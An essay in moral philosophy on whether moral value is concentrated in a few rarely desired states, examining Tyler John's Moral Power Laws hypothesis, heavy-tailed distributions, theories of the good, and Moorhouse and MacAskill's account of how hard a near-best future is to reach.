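# Is moral value concentrated in a small part of what humans care about?

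## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Philosophers who study the long-term future ask what would make it go well and how much better one good future could be than another. The answer depends partly on how concentrated moral value is. Value may be spread fairly evenly across the things people like and would choose to create, or nearly all of it may lie in a small part of them that few people want very much. This affects how good we should expect a future shaped by ordinary human wants to be, even one free of war, poverty and early extinction.

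Suppose people someday control the matter and energy of many star systems and divide them among the things they like. Much goes to nature reserves on habitable planets, much to large families, a good deal to games, scholarship and cathedrals, and 1 per cent to a project that only a few enthusiasts care about. Suppose also that the value of the whole is the sum of the value of the parts. If a unit of resources does about equal good wherever people spend it, any division achieves nearly all the possible value. If the enthusiasts' project does a thousand times as much good per unit as anything else, the division above achieves only about 1 per cent of the possible value, most of it from that project.

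Two works from 2025 set the terms for this question. The philosopher Tyler John proposed that value really is as lopsided as in the second case. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) concluded that probably only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what humanity could achieve.

### The Moral Power Laws hypothesis

John's Moral Power Laws hypothesis concerns humanly valued states: states of the world that people like for their own sake, or would like if someone described them in detail, and would want to create or preserve. This definition excludes money and other mere means, but includes states that nobody has yet imagined. He claims that moral value follows a power law across these states when each state is weighted by how strongly people want it. Roughly, a few of the things people like are worth many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the rest, and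 those few attract only a small share of human desire.

He explains the idea with an imaginary line plot. The horizontal axis shows humanly valued states in order of increasing moral value, and each state takes up more of the axis the more people want it. The vertical axis shows moral value on a linear scale. If the hypothesis is true, the line is shaped like a hockey stick, almost flat for nearly the whole width and then rising sharply at the right-hand edge.

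We can also use the plot to roughly answer the question about dividing up star systems. Suppose each want receives resources in proportion to its width, and the line's height is the value a unit of resources yields there. The average value per unit is then the line's average height, and the most a unit could yield is its greatest height. The average is half the maximum on a straight slope that starts from zero, but only a tiny fraction of it on a hockey stick. John considers fractions as small as 10^-20.

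The standard example at the far right is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Hedonium*. Some writers call it "utilitronium", while others reserve that word for whatever a utilitarian ultimately values, which could be satisfied preferences. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) describes how an AI with pleasure as its final goal might make hedonium. It would run euphoric digital minds without any faculty that pleasure does not require, such as memory, perception or language. It might simulate those minds coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, and let many minds share most of their machinery. John supposes that hardly anyone wants this. On a moral view that counts only pleasure, hedonium would therefore be a very tall point on the plot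 with very little width.

A state that nobody would want, even after a full description, has no width, so the hypothesis doesn't cover it. If the best things in the universe were states like this, the line across the states humans value could slope gently and John's hypothesis would be false, but people who followed their wants would still miss nearly all moral value. The hypothesis therefore covers only one way human wants and moral value could diverge, in which people care about the best things but too little.

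John makes the claim chiefly about the distant future. Today biology and scarcity limit people to creating a small range of things, but an advanced civilisation could make almost anything that physics allows. Moorhouse, who commented on a draft of John's essay, agrees that this wider range of options is important. People with different values can now agree about which states are promising because most of the goods they pursue are scarce means to many ends. Their disagreement about ends starts to matter once they can achieve nearly any end.

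### Heavy tails and power laws

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values, here the largest ones. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts the heights of people with the populations of towns. The tallest man on record was 272 centimetres tall and the shortest was 57, a ratio of 4.8. New York had 8 million inhabitants in the 2000 census and the smallest American town on record had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. An average is a good guide to heights, but *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the mean population of an American city, town or village in 2000 as 8,226, which is of little use because a significant fraction of the population lives in cities several orders of magnitude larger.

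Heights have a light tail. Each further increase of a fixed size, such as ten centimetres, cuts the number of taller people by at least some constant factor, so extremely tall people are very rare. A heavy tail thins more slowly, and extreme cases stay common enough to make up much of the total. Some authors call such distributions "fat-tailed".

A power law, or Pareto distribution, is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the share of cases above a value x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest value at which the law holds and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x always divides this share by 2^α, whether x goes from ten to twenty or from one million to two million. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. For American cities of more than 40,000 people, Newman's estimate of α is 1.3 (he reports 2.3 because he uses the exponent of the density, which is larger by one). On that estimate, cities of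 more than a million people are about a twentieth as common as cities of more than 100,000, and Newman calculates that the largest tenth of cities house about 60 per cent of the population. The law often holds only for large values. The economist Vilfredo Pareto found it in the incomes of the wealthiest people, according to *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026).

Readers of John's essay objected to the name. Moorhouse asked why value should follow a power law specifically, when other distributions also make the most valuable states rare. One is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve and the quantity itself can vary enormously. Newman thinks the numbers of North American birds by species, which span more than five orders of magnitude, are probably log-normal. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that researchers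 had conjectured to follow power laws and ruled the power law out for some of them. For the rest, they warn that the most anyone can say is that the data are consistent with a power law. Even with data, as for wealth, the distribution can be hard to identify. Newman fits a power law to the fortunes of the richest Americans, while Moorhouse and MacAskill call individual wealth roughly log-normal. Identifying the distribution of moral value is harder still, because nobody has a sample of moral values to fit a curve to.

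Moorhouse also objected that a pure power law has no largest value, whereas there is presumably a best possible state of the world, or several equally good ones. John therefore needs a power law with a maximum. Newman suggests, for example, that the sizes of forest fires may follow a power law with an exponential cut-off, beyond which the frequency of fires falls much faster as size increases. Adding a maximum arguably helps John, because he needs a greatest height to compare the average height with.

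Another reader doubted that power laws are all that common in nature, and said that the processes known to generate them, such as network effects, seem to have no counterpart for moral value. John accepted most of this. He does imagine that pleasure would follow a power law as someone optimised matter for it more and more, but he grants that he gave no argument for that exact form and says that his main point needs only a heavy tail across humanly valued states. That seems right for the direction of the argument, but the size of the loss depends on the distribution's exact form, which John leaves open. A distribution that spans two orders of magnitude and one that spans twenty can both have heavy tails, but only a span of about twenty could produce a fraction like 10^-20.

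### Three different distributions

Heavy tails come up in three places in this debate, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

John's distribution is over the states humans value, weighted by human desire. Moorhouse and MacAskill are mostly concerned with value-efficiency, the moral value that a given use produces per unit of resources, and their distribution is over the likely uses of resources. Value can vary much more than value-efficiency when states differ in size. If value adds up, a galaxy of contented villages is worth billions of times more than one such village, but every village produces the same value per unit of resources, so value-efficiency does not vary. When people divide a fixed stock of resources, value-efficiency determines how much they lose by choosing badly, which is why the height of John's line had to represent value per unit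 in the calculation above.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value-efficiency probably has a heavy tail, and they note that heavy tails are common in wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations. These examples make the idea less unusual, but they are weak evidence about moral value. Cities, for instance, grow by processes that have no obvious bearing on how much good a unit of energy can do.

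The remaining distribution assigns probabilities to how good the whole future will be. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that this distribution's tails may be so heavy that the future has no expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. He models life in the distant future as isolated clusters, perhaps settlements in galaxies that the expansion of the universe has carried out of one another's reach. Each cluster has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out, independently of the rest. Total value is proportional to the clusters' combined years of survival. For simplicity, Wilkinson assumes that the average year is equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount.

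If founding is at least as probable as dying out, very large totals remain too probable for the expected value to exist. The positive and negative halves of the sum are both infinite, and they do not cancel to any definite number. Wilkinson mostly works with a simpler distribution that behaves the same way, which he calls the Aquila game. Its tail exponent, in the notation used for cities, is one half. He adds that any probability above zero that the future resembles the model leaves the expected value of every available option undefined, at least for someone who counts all lives impartially and adds up their value.

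None of this depends on people wanting the wrong things. The heavy tails in Wilkinson's model come from the number of clusters and how long they last, so they would be just as heavy if every cluster used its resources perfectly, or if all of them used their resources equally badly. Conversely, value could be very unequal across humanly valued states while observers felt sure that the future would turn out in one particular, mediocre way. Moorhouse makes a related point against John. A random arrangement of matter is astronomically unlikely to be a car, but people build cars all the time because they set out to. Similarly, excellent states are not improbable just because they are rare among the things people desire. Their probability depends largely on how hard they are to bring about and on whether anyone with resources ends up aiming at them.

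### Fragility, rarity and unity

Moorhouse also distinguishes three properties that people often conflate when they call value "concentrated". Fragility is how much value changes when the state of the world changes slightly. Rarity depends on the fraction of all states that are more than half as valuable as the best one. Unity is whether the best states are close together or separated by states of zero or negative value.

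John's hypothesis is a claim about rarity, and it uses desire to measure how much room each state takes up. Some of the considerations he offers for it concern fragility instead. For instance, he suggests that there is probably a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious physical systems, so a minute change to a system could make an all-or-nothing difference to its value. Moorhouse accepts the sharp line but regards it as weak evidence for the hypothesis. A sharp boundary can enclose a large region, just as a person one step from the sea can be standing on a continent that covers half the map. A sharp line does create a danger of ending up on the wrong side by mistake, particularly if nobody knows where it is.

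People can also confuse the value of a state with the expected value of the world once it is in that state, which includes the value of whatever is likely to follow. Changing a vote count by one after an election can greatly change the expected value while hardly changing the value of the state itself. Expected value is bound to be fragile in this way because small events sometimes have large effects, so its fragility is not evidence that good outcomes are rare.

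Unity affects what a society can do about rarity. If the best states are all close to one another, gradual improvement from a nearby state may lead to them, and people who aim at slightly different targets will all do fairly well. If the best states are far apart, a blend of two excellent plans may be worse than either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a great future to an expedition looking for an uninhabited island. The size of the island represents rarity, and they treat the quality of the ship's navigation as a separate matter.

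### From extinction to the best feasible future

The claim that a future achieves "a small fraction" of the possible value requires more than a ranking of futures from worse to better, because a ranking does not define "half as good". Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define these quantities.

They fix two points. Extinction, by which they mean that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1. It is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution over all futures. Any other future then gets its number from a comparison. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. It is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future with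 extinction otherwise. In general,

The value of a future F, written V(F), is the probability p at which getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p.

Futures worse than extinction have negative value. For example, a future has value −1 if an even chance between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

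The share captured by a future is its value as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it captures more than half of that value, and near-best, or a eutopia, if it captures at least nine tenths. They attach no special importance to the halfway mark, so a move from 0.45 to 0.55, which crosses it, is worth the same as a move from 0.1 to 0.2.

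Defining the top of the scale by a percentile has a technical advantage over using an average, because every probability distribution has a 99.99th percentile, but some, including Wilkinson's, have no expected value. The scale also allows values above 1. About one future in ten thousand would be at least as good as the one worth 1, and if the distribution has a heavy upper tail, some could be far better.

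The gambles also show what follows from giving a future a low value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it, as they choose. They are free to live more or less as they like, and war and needless suffering are gone. If this world's value is below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having the utopia for certain. If its value is 0.01, even a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of the best feasible future would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that these conclusions are not intuitively obvious, although they come to accept that worlds of this sort may fall far short of the best feasible future. Someone can accept these conclusions and still refuse to impose the gamble on anybody, because the scale measures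 only which prospect is better, and many moral views limit what people may do to bring about the better prospect.

The scale applies only to moral views on which any two prospects can be compared and the other standard axioms of expected utility theory hold, including transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Someone who thinks that a universe of wild planets and a universe of digital minds are incomparable cannot say what share of the best feasible future either one captures, and John counts that position among those on which his hypothesis fails.

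## What different theories of the good imply about concentration

John's hypothesis combines a claim about value with a claim about desire. A theory of the good bears only on the claim about value, because it determines which of the states people care about hold most of the value. If most people want those states above everything else, the hypothesis is false, even if everything else is nearly worthless. Assessing the hypothesis under any theory therefore also requires knowing how much people want the states that hold most of the value.

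### Pleasure

Classical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, fits the hypothesis best. If hedonism is true, the most valuable use of resources is hedonium, which John supposes hardly anyone wants. People mostly want pleasure for themselves and those they love, and in the form of meals, music and company.

Evolution gives some reason to expect these ordinary pleasures to fall well short of what is possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that pleasure and pain evolved because they motivated behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce, not because they made them happy. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures, and the pleasure of high status is scarce because it requires outranking other people. An engineered mind without these limits might enjoy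 intense pleasure almost all the time.

More speculatively, such a mind might feel more intense pleasure than any human can. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, while no meal or mating offers a comparable gain per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst torments. By itself, this argument supports a gain only as large as the present gap between the worst pains and the best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom add that bliss further outside human experience might be possible, but evolution gives no evidence of how intense it could be.

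Even a convinced hedonist would not know exactly what to fill the universe with. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists several open questions about the value of experiences, such as whether their duration should be measured by the clock or by how long they seem to last. If apparent duration is what counts, a mind that runs very fast can fit much more value into each hour. If consciousness comes in degrees and larger minds have more of it, one enormous mind might be better than billions of small ones. Hedonists who answered these questions differently would choose different things, and each might think the others had wasted most of the universe.

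### Satisfied preferences

On preference-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The most resource-efficient way to produce value may then be to create minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody presses a certain red button at least once. If every satisfied preference of every possible mind counts equally, the best future contains as many of these minds as possible. Hardly anyone wants that, so this version of the theory supports John about as strongly as hedonism does.

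Few philosophers hold the theory in such a simple form. Some exclude preferences they consider unreasonable, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that the person endorse the preference, or that satisfying it bring joy. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could meet such requirements with few resources, because virtual reality could supply close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement. The requirements still weaken the case for John's hypothesis, because they make the best states less like button-pressing and more like things that people like and might choose to create.

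The answer also depends on whose preferences count. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, creating digital minds is probably good if adding happy people makes the world better; otherwise, whether it is good depends on whether existing beings benefit. If only the preferences of people who will exist anyway count, value cannot diverge very far from what those people want, and John's hypothesis is probably false.

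### Objective goods and happiness machines

Objective-list theories count several things as good for a person, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue, whose value does not depend wholly on what the person feels or wants. Perfectionist theories similarly locate the good in developing and exercising excellent capacities. Shulman and Bostrom argue that many of these goods could take extreme forms. A machine could understand far more than any human, or begin its life with perfect moral motivation. Friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and designers could recombine these elements so that digital minds sustain more and deeper friendships for far longer than humans can.

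People already want knowledge and friendship for their own sake, so the mismatch with human desire is smaller than for hedonism. Its size depends on how much more valuable the best possible forms of each good are than ordinary ones. If two ordinary friends already have most of what makes friendship valuable, a society of ordinary friends does well. But if purpose-built minds could have friendships a million times more valuable for the same resources, that society misses nearly all the value it could have produced, even though it cares about the right kind of thing.

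Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast two futures to show how much these theories can disagree. One is filled with "happiness machines", blissful beings that have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. In the other, people lead rich lives of striving, understanding, friendship and appreciation of beauty. On an objective-list theory, the machines' lives may contain almost nothing of value. If only conscious experience matters, the second future wastes a tremendous amount of resources that could have supported happiness machines.

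The contrast shows how much value could be lost by acting on the wrong theory. It is weaker evidence that value is concentrated, because the two theories cannot both be true. Most people probably want the life of striving. If an objective-list theory is true, they want roughly what is valuable, and following their wants could go well. If hedonism is true, pursuing that life would lose them nearly all the value they could have had. The example therefore supports John's hypothesis only to the extent that hedonism is plausible.

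An objective-list theorist also needs a further assumption to conclude that happiness machines are nearly worthless. Many lists include pleasure, and if the theorist adds up the goods without limiting how much pleasure can contribute, the machines may be worth a great deal. They might even be the best use of resources, since the good that is easiest to produce in bulk will outweigh the others. To avoid this, the theorist can say that pleasure is worth little without autonomy and understanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a model of this kind, in which the value of the future is a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. On that model, a future of happy and free clones could still be far from ideal.

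### Variety

Some philosophers think a world is better if it contains many kinds of good thing. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, traces this idea to the "principle of plenitude" in Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. According to the principle, a perfectly good God would create many forms of worthwhile life, not just the best one.

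John illustrates how fragile value can be with views that value diversity for its own sake. On these views, he says, a thousand identical spheres have only a thousandth of the value of a thousand spheres that each differ by one electron. This example weakens his hypothesis more than it supports it. If one electron is enough to make two things different, almost any large collection of objects is fully diverse, so a society would almost certainly get the value of diversity, whatever its members wanted.

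MacAskill's theory avoids this by treating near-duplicates much like exact copies. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own point and the points close to it. The first copies of an experience add almost as much light as the original, but further copies and near-copies add less and less, because each point has a maximum brightness. The value of the world is the total light across the wheel, minus a corresponding total for bad experiences. Changing one electron would leave an experience at practically the same point, so the altered version would add hardly more value than an exact copy.

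A different sort of concentration is also possible. In his published replies to comments on the draft of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible if all the lives were of human origin or inspired by human life, and such lives took up only a small part of the wheel. Most people who value variety probably have in mind different cultures, characters and landscapes, and few want forms of experience that no human could recognise.

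The size of the fraction depends on how much of the wheel represents human-like experience, which the theory leaves open. In a simplified version with nine types of experience, endless copies of one life can achieve up to six of the nine possible units of value (two thirds). MacAskill thinks the full theory should have trillions of trillions of types, so a single life would cover a tiny part of the wheel. But he also says that our considered moral judgements should determine what counts as variety worth having. Someone who thinks that alien forms of joy add little to a world that already has every kind of human joy can therefore assign most of the wheel to human-like experience.

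### Goods that outrank any amount of others

John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that no quantity of a lower pleasure can make up for the loss of a higher one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two forms that such a view can take:

- A good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. W. D. Ross thought that virtue stood in this relation to pleasure.
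- A good is weakly superior to another if some sufficiently large amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Derek Parfit claimed that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternal life whose only pleasures were muzak and potatoes.

If the best goods are superior in either sense, a vast future without them may be worth less than a small one with them. Value would then be concentrated in the superior goods. But by Mill's test, one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. So well-informed people, by definition, want higher pleasures very much. John's definition of humanly valued states includes whatever people would want after a full description, so higher pleasures should take up a good deal of space on his plot. Someone may still prefer higher pleasures when asked and spend most evenings on lower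 ones. But if a society put a tenth of its resources into the superior goods, and their value simply added up, it would get about a tenth of the value it could have had. For the fraction to be as small as 10^-20, the society would have to put almost no resources into the superior goods.

John says that if there is a precise border between higher and lower pleasures, a tiny amount of a pleasure just above it will be vastly better than a lot of a pleasure just below it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove something similar but weaker. If one good is superior to another, and a long series of slight worsenings leads from the better good to the worse, then some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one, even though it is only marginally better.

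One good can be weakly superior to another even if a single unit of it is only slightly better. Suppose that one concert is worth 0.6, two are worth 1.2, and so on without limit. One evening of television is worth 0.5, but each further evening adds half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches 1. Two concerts are then better than any amount of television, although one concert is worth only 0.1 more than one evening.

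John's claim about tiny amounts requires strong superiority between neighbours in the series, which does not follow merely from strong superiority between its two ends. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* applies a theorem by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to bad things and describes series in which the last member is strongly inferior to the first, although no member is strongly inferior to the one before it. Deriving a strong break between neighbours requires a further assumption about how items combine into wholes. Still, weak superiority matters a great deal in a very large future. If the choice is between a million concerts and a million evenings of television, the concerts are worth more than 600,000 times as much.

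### Human relationships and wild nature

Views that give special worth to human relationships are much less favourable to John, because people care intensely about their families and friends. On such a view, the most efficient source of value may be quite large. A commenter on MacAskill's replies imagined a theory on which relationships are part of a good life, but relationships with one's own clones are less valuable. The best future would then require creating whole communities rather than endlessly copying one happy person. The commenter thought that endless copies of an improved Earth would not be obviously worse than a more varied world. Many more people would probably want such a future than want hedonium.

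On views that attach special importance to human values in general, the danger is different: nearly everything worthwhile could be lost because human wants had stopped shaping the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which this could happen, where digital beings receive full voting rights, multiply faster than humans and end up controlling most of society.

Views that value wild nature differ in how much value they imply would be lost if people settled space. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an environmentalist perspective on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve. People like nature, but many would also like to settle other planets. Suppose that every untouched star system is equally valuable and that settlers leave a third of them alone. The future then captures only a third of the possible value, even though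 no small subset of systems holds almost all of it. If only living ecosystems matter, a society that protected Earth and other planets with life might lose very little, unless creating new ecosystems also counts.

### How far evolved brains are from the best

John also offers a general argument that does not depend on hedonism. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be enough for 430 rats or fewer than 300 million nematode worms (John says 86 billion worms, but each has about 300 neurons). A thousand times as many neurons could make a thousand human brains or a single enormous one. John argues that it would be very surprising if human brains were the best of these arrangements. He generalises that our evolved biology is probably nowhere near the best possible source of anything, and that people attached to earthly things will therefore miss most of the value.

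The argument makes it likely that human brains are not exactly the best, but it does not show that they are worse by orders of magnitude. The size of the gap depends on how value changes with the size of a brain. Suppose the value of a brain's experiences is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power. If the power is 1, every division of the neurons is equally good. If it is 1.1, the archangel's brain produces about twice as much value per neuron as a human brain, so a future of human brains has about half the value of a future of archangels. If the power is 2, the archangel's brain produces a thousand times as much value per neuron. If the power is below 1, the worms' brains produce more value per neuron than human brains, by a factor of about 7 if the power is 0.9 and about 17,000 if it is 0.5. John's thought experiment gives no reason to prefer any of these powers.

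Moorhouse noted in his comments on the essay that value might increase more than proportionally with the amount of optimised matter, for instance with brain size, which would support the hypothesis. He also gave a weak reason to expect a limit. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, they would take time to cross a brain the size of Jupiter, so it would not be very different from many smaller brains that exchange a lot of information with a delay.

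John's generalisation to "anything" goes too far. Evolution did not select for pleasure as such, so if hedonism is true, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human brains were the best source of value. But if the good consists partly in living a recognisably human life, human brains are well suited to it by definition. Objective goods such as understanding fall in between. Humans evolved to value understanding and have some talent for it, but it would not be surprising if other minds could do far better.

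### Sharp boundaries

As Moorhouse also pointed out, the sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems does not show that the best states are far more valuable than the rest. Everything on the conscious side could be about equally valuable. To get a heavy tail, John would need large differences in value among conscious systems, and the line is not evidence of any.

Several conditions together could make valuable states rare. Suppose something has value only if it meets ten independent conditions, and half of what people want meets each one. Then only about one part in a thousand of what people want would have any value. This supports John's view only if the correct theory has many conditions and people's desires do not track them. Desires do seem to track the condition of being conscious fairly well, since most people who hope for descendants hope for conscious ones, even if they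 might misjudge which machines are conscious.

### Views on which the hypothesis fails or weakens

John names several views on which his hypothesis is false. On one of them, happiness has diminishing returns, so more of it matters little once there is already a lot. His first example of the most extreme version was average utilitarianism, on which the value of a population depends on how well off its members are on average. A reader correctly objected that the average life could still be far better than it is today, and that difference in quality matters on the average view even though the number of lives doesn't. If engineered minds could have lives a thousand times as good as the best human lives, a future of happy humans would achieve less than a thousandth of the best average. John agreed that he should have chosen another example, and suggested a view on which additional happiness has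 no value once there is enough.

John also mentions a view on which human brains happen to be very good at producing value, and another on which the most computationally efficient world happens to be the happiest. People with a human-centred account of the good do not have to rely on such luck, for the reason given above, but he does not discuss them separately.

The remaining view on his list is that many possible futures cannot be compared. He concludes that someone who holds it would be indifferent between them, but this does not follow. A small improvement to one of two equally good futures makes it better than the other, whereas a small improvement to one of two incomparable futures may leave them incomparable. Some comparisons may also still be possible. A person might be unable to rank a universe of wild planets against a universe of digital minds and still be sure that both are far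 better than common-sense utopia. Value could then still be concentrated in a few kinds of future for this person, although no single number would express how concentrated it is.

John calls these views strikingly unattractive. He has good grounds for saying this of average utilitarianism, which implies that adding a few tormented lives to a very happy world can be better than adding many happy lives slightly below its average. But the main alternative, the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, has severe problems too. According to Forethought's draft, it implies that a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering together with enough lives that are barely worth living. Philosophers adopted several of the rival views, including superior goods, largely to avoid such conclusions. Someone who rejects every view that has a repellent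 implication will have to reject the total view as well, and so lose one of the simplest arguments for John's hypothesis.

The charge is least convincing when made against incomparability. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* applies the work of the philosophers Ruth Chang, on values that resist comparison, and Larry Temkin, on the possibility that "better than" is not transitive. It puts the chance that a strong form of Temkin's claim is correct at 20 per cent. That figure is only one writer's judgement, but if Temkin is right, no scale from 0 to 1 can represent the value of futures. John is also less dismissive elsewhere in his essay. One objection he considers is that people's values may not settle choices between very strange futures, and he calls it a good objection that nobody can dismiss.

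John also claimed that people who accept diminishing returns to happiness are unlikely to focus on extinction and the long-term future. A reader replied that people who think extinction could come soon have reason to worry about it without looking far ahead. John admitted that he had been too quick, partly withdrew the claim, and added an example. Someone who thinks that utility matters little beyond the first trillion people would still see value in preventing extinction, but would see less in making sure that the right future follows. This view is coherent and weakens the hypothesis considerably, although the effect of an upper limit on value depends on how the limit works.

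### Adding up parts and judging wholes

In a discussion of his essay, John asked whether his hypothesis is more likely to be true if value adds up part by part or if it depends on the whole, but he had no settled answer. He said that views on which the parts contribute independently seem more favourable to it at first sight. But he could also imagine a view on which nothing has any value unless everything goes right forever, which would make value as concentrated as possible.

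Philosophers call a view separable if what happens in one place never affects how much something elsewhere contributes to total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on such a view there must be a most efficient arrangement of resources at some scale, and that the best future repeats it as often as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem and shows that it also affects some views that are not separable, including the average view. His proof starts with a world of varied and excellent lives. Raising everyone to the level of the happiest person makes this world better. If only the number of lives at each level of happiness matters, the improved world is exactly as good as a world of identical copies of that person. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world. Few people want to live in a universe of copies, so this result counts against the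 hope that human wants and moral value coincide.

On separable views, however, partial success still counts. If 1 per cent of resources go to the best use and the rest do no harm, the future captures at least 1 per cent of the possible value. This guarantee fails if value depends on the whole rather than on each part separately. For example, if value is the product of ten factors and one is zero, the total is zero.

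But on some views of this kind, the mixtures that people produce without trying are quite valuable. Suppose that value is the product of the resources spent on two goods. An even split is best, a split of 90 to 10 still achieves 36 per cent of the maximum, and spending everything on one good achieves nothing. A population with varied tastes would therefore do quite well, while an optimiser that pursued only one good could do terribly. So John's question probably has no general answer. Value that depends on the whole is more concentrated when the whole requires unanimity or perfection, and less concentrated when it requires a mixture that people with different wants would create anyway.

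Each of these comparisons supports a conditional conclusion, such as that value is probably concentrated if hedonism is true and pleasure can be produced far more efficiently than human brains produce it. None of them is evidence that hedonism is true. Counting the theories on each side would not help, because philosophers can divide one theory into ten variants or treat ten as one. Someone who thinks hedonism has a 20 per cent chance of being true can conclude that there is up to a 20 per cent chance that value is concentrated for hedonist reasons, but they need other arguments to support their estimate for hedonism.

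## Whether large scale can make up for poor use of resources

A theory of the good determines which uses of resources are best. How much value a future loses when people choose other uses also depends on how total value grows as a civilisation controls more resources. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, every star system put to a second-rate use is a loss. If value levels off early, a large civilisation could use nearly all its resources badly and still come close to the best feasible future.

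Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great on that view, and fussy if very few are. More exactly, they count a view as fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely (a probability below 1 per cent, for instance), assuming that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. If a fussy view is correct, the future may still go very well, but probably only if people deliberately aim at the good.

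### Linear views

On a linear view, the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, because twice as many galaxies can support twice as many happy lives. Linear views are separable at large scales, which means the value of what happens in one galaxy doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

A future can then fall short because people leave resources unused. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would capture one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would use the other galaxies very well. A common-sense utopia around one of the roughly 10^22 stars within reach would capture at most about 10^-22 of that value.

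A future can also fall short because people use resources poorly. If a civilisation settles every galaxy but gets only a thousandth of the possible value from each unit of resources, it captures a thousandth of the total, and no galaxies are left to make up the difference. A heavy tail in value-efficiency, where a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, therefore matters most on linear views, which hold that value grows in proportion to the resources used. If typical uses were three quarters as good as the best one, a civilisation that settled everything would be mostly great whatever people chose. If almost all uses are thousands of times worse than the best, it would be mostly great only if most resources went to something very close to the best use.

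Moorhouse and MacAskill add that this argument is fairly robust to doubt about whether the distribution has a heavy tail, since anyone who is unsure should have an expected distribution that does. When we average a heavy-tailed distribution with a light-tailed one, nearly all the extreme values come from the heavy-tailed one. This is true, but it doesn't show that ordinary uses will capture little, because the heavy-tailed possibility isn't made more likely by containing most of the expected value. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that value-efficiency hardly varies should also think there is at least an even chance that a civilisation that settled everything would capture most of the value.

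Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether resources might have diminishing returns even for a classical utilitarian. A civilisation might try to produce infinite value, for example, and start with the most promising methods. Or it might try to bargain with distant civilisations it can never contact, by predicting what they would do in return, and start with the most valuable partners. In either case the first resources would achieve more than later ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the civilisation would still need to pursue something very specific and unusual, so classical utilitarianism would remain fussy.

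The main objection to linear views concerns gambles. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. If a near-best future has a value of about 1, the gamble is worth roughly 10^-5 and the utopia at most about 10^-22, so the gamble is about 10^17 times better. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) report that their intuitions strongly favour the utopia even over a 10 per cent chance of the best future, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. Refusing to impose such a gamble on anyone may not answer the objection, because it can still seem wrong that the gamble is the better prospect.

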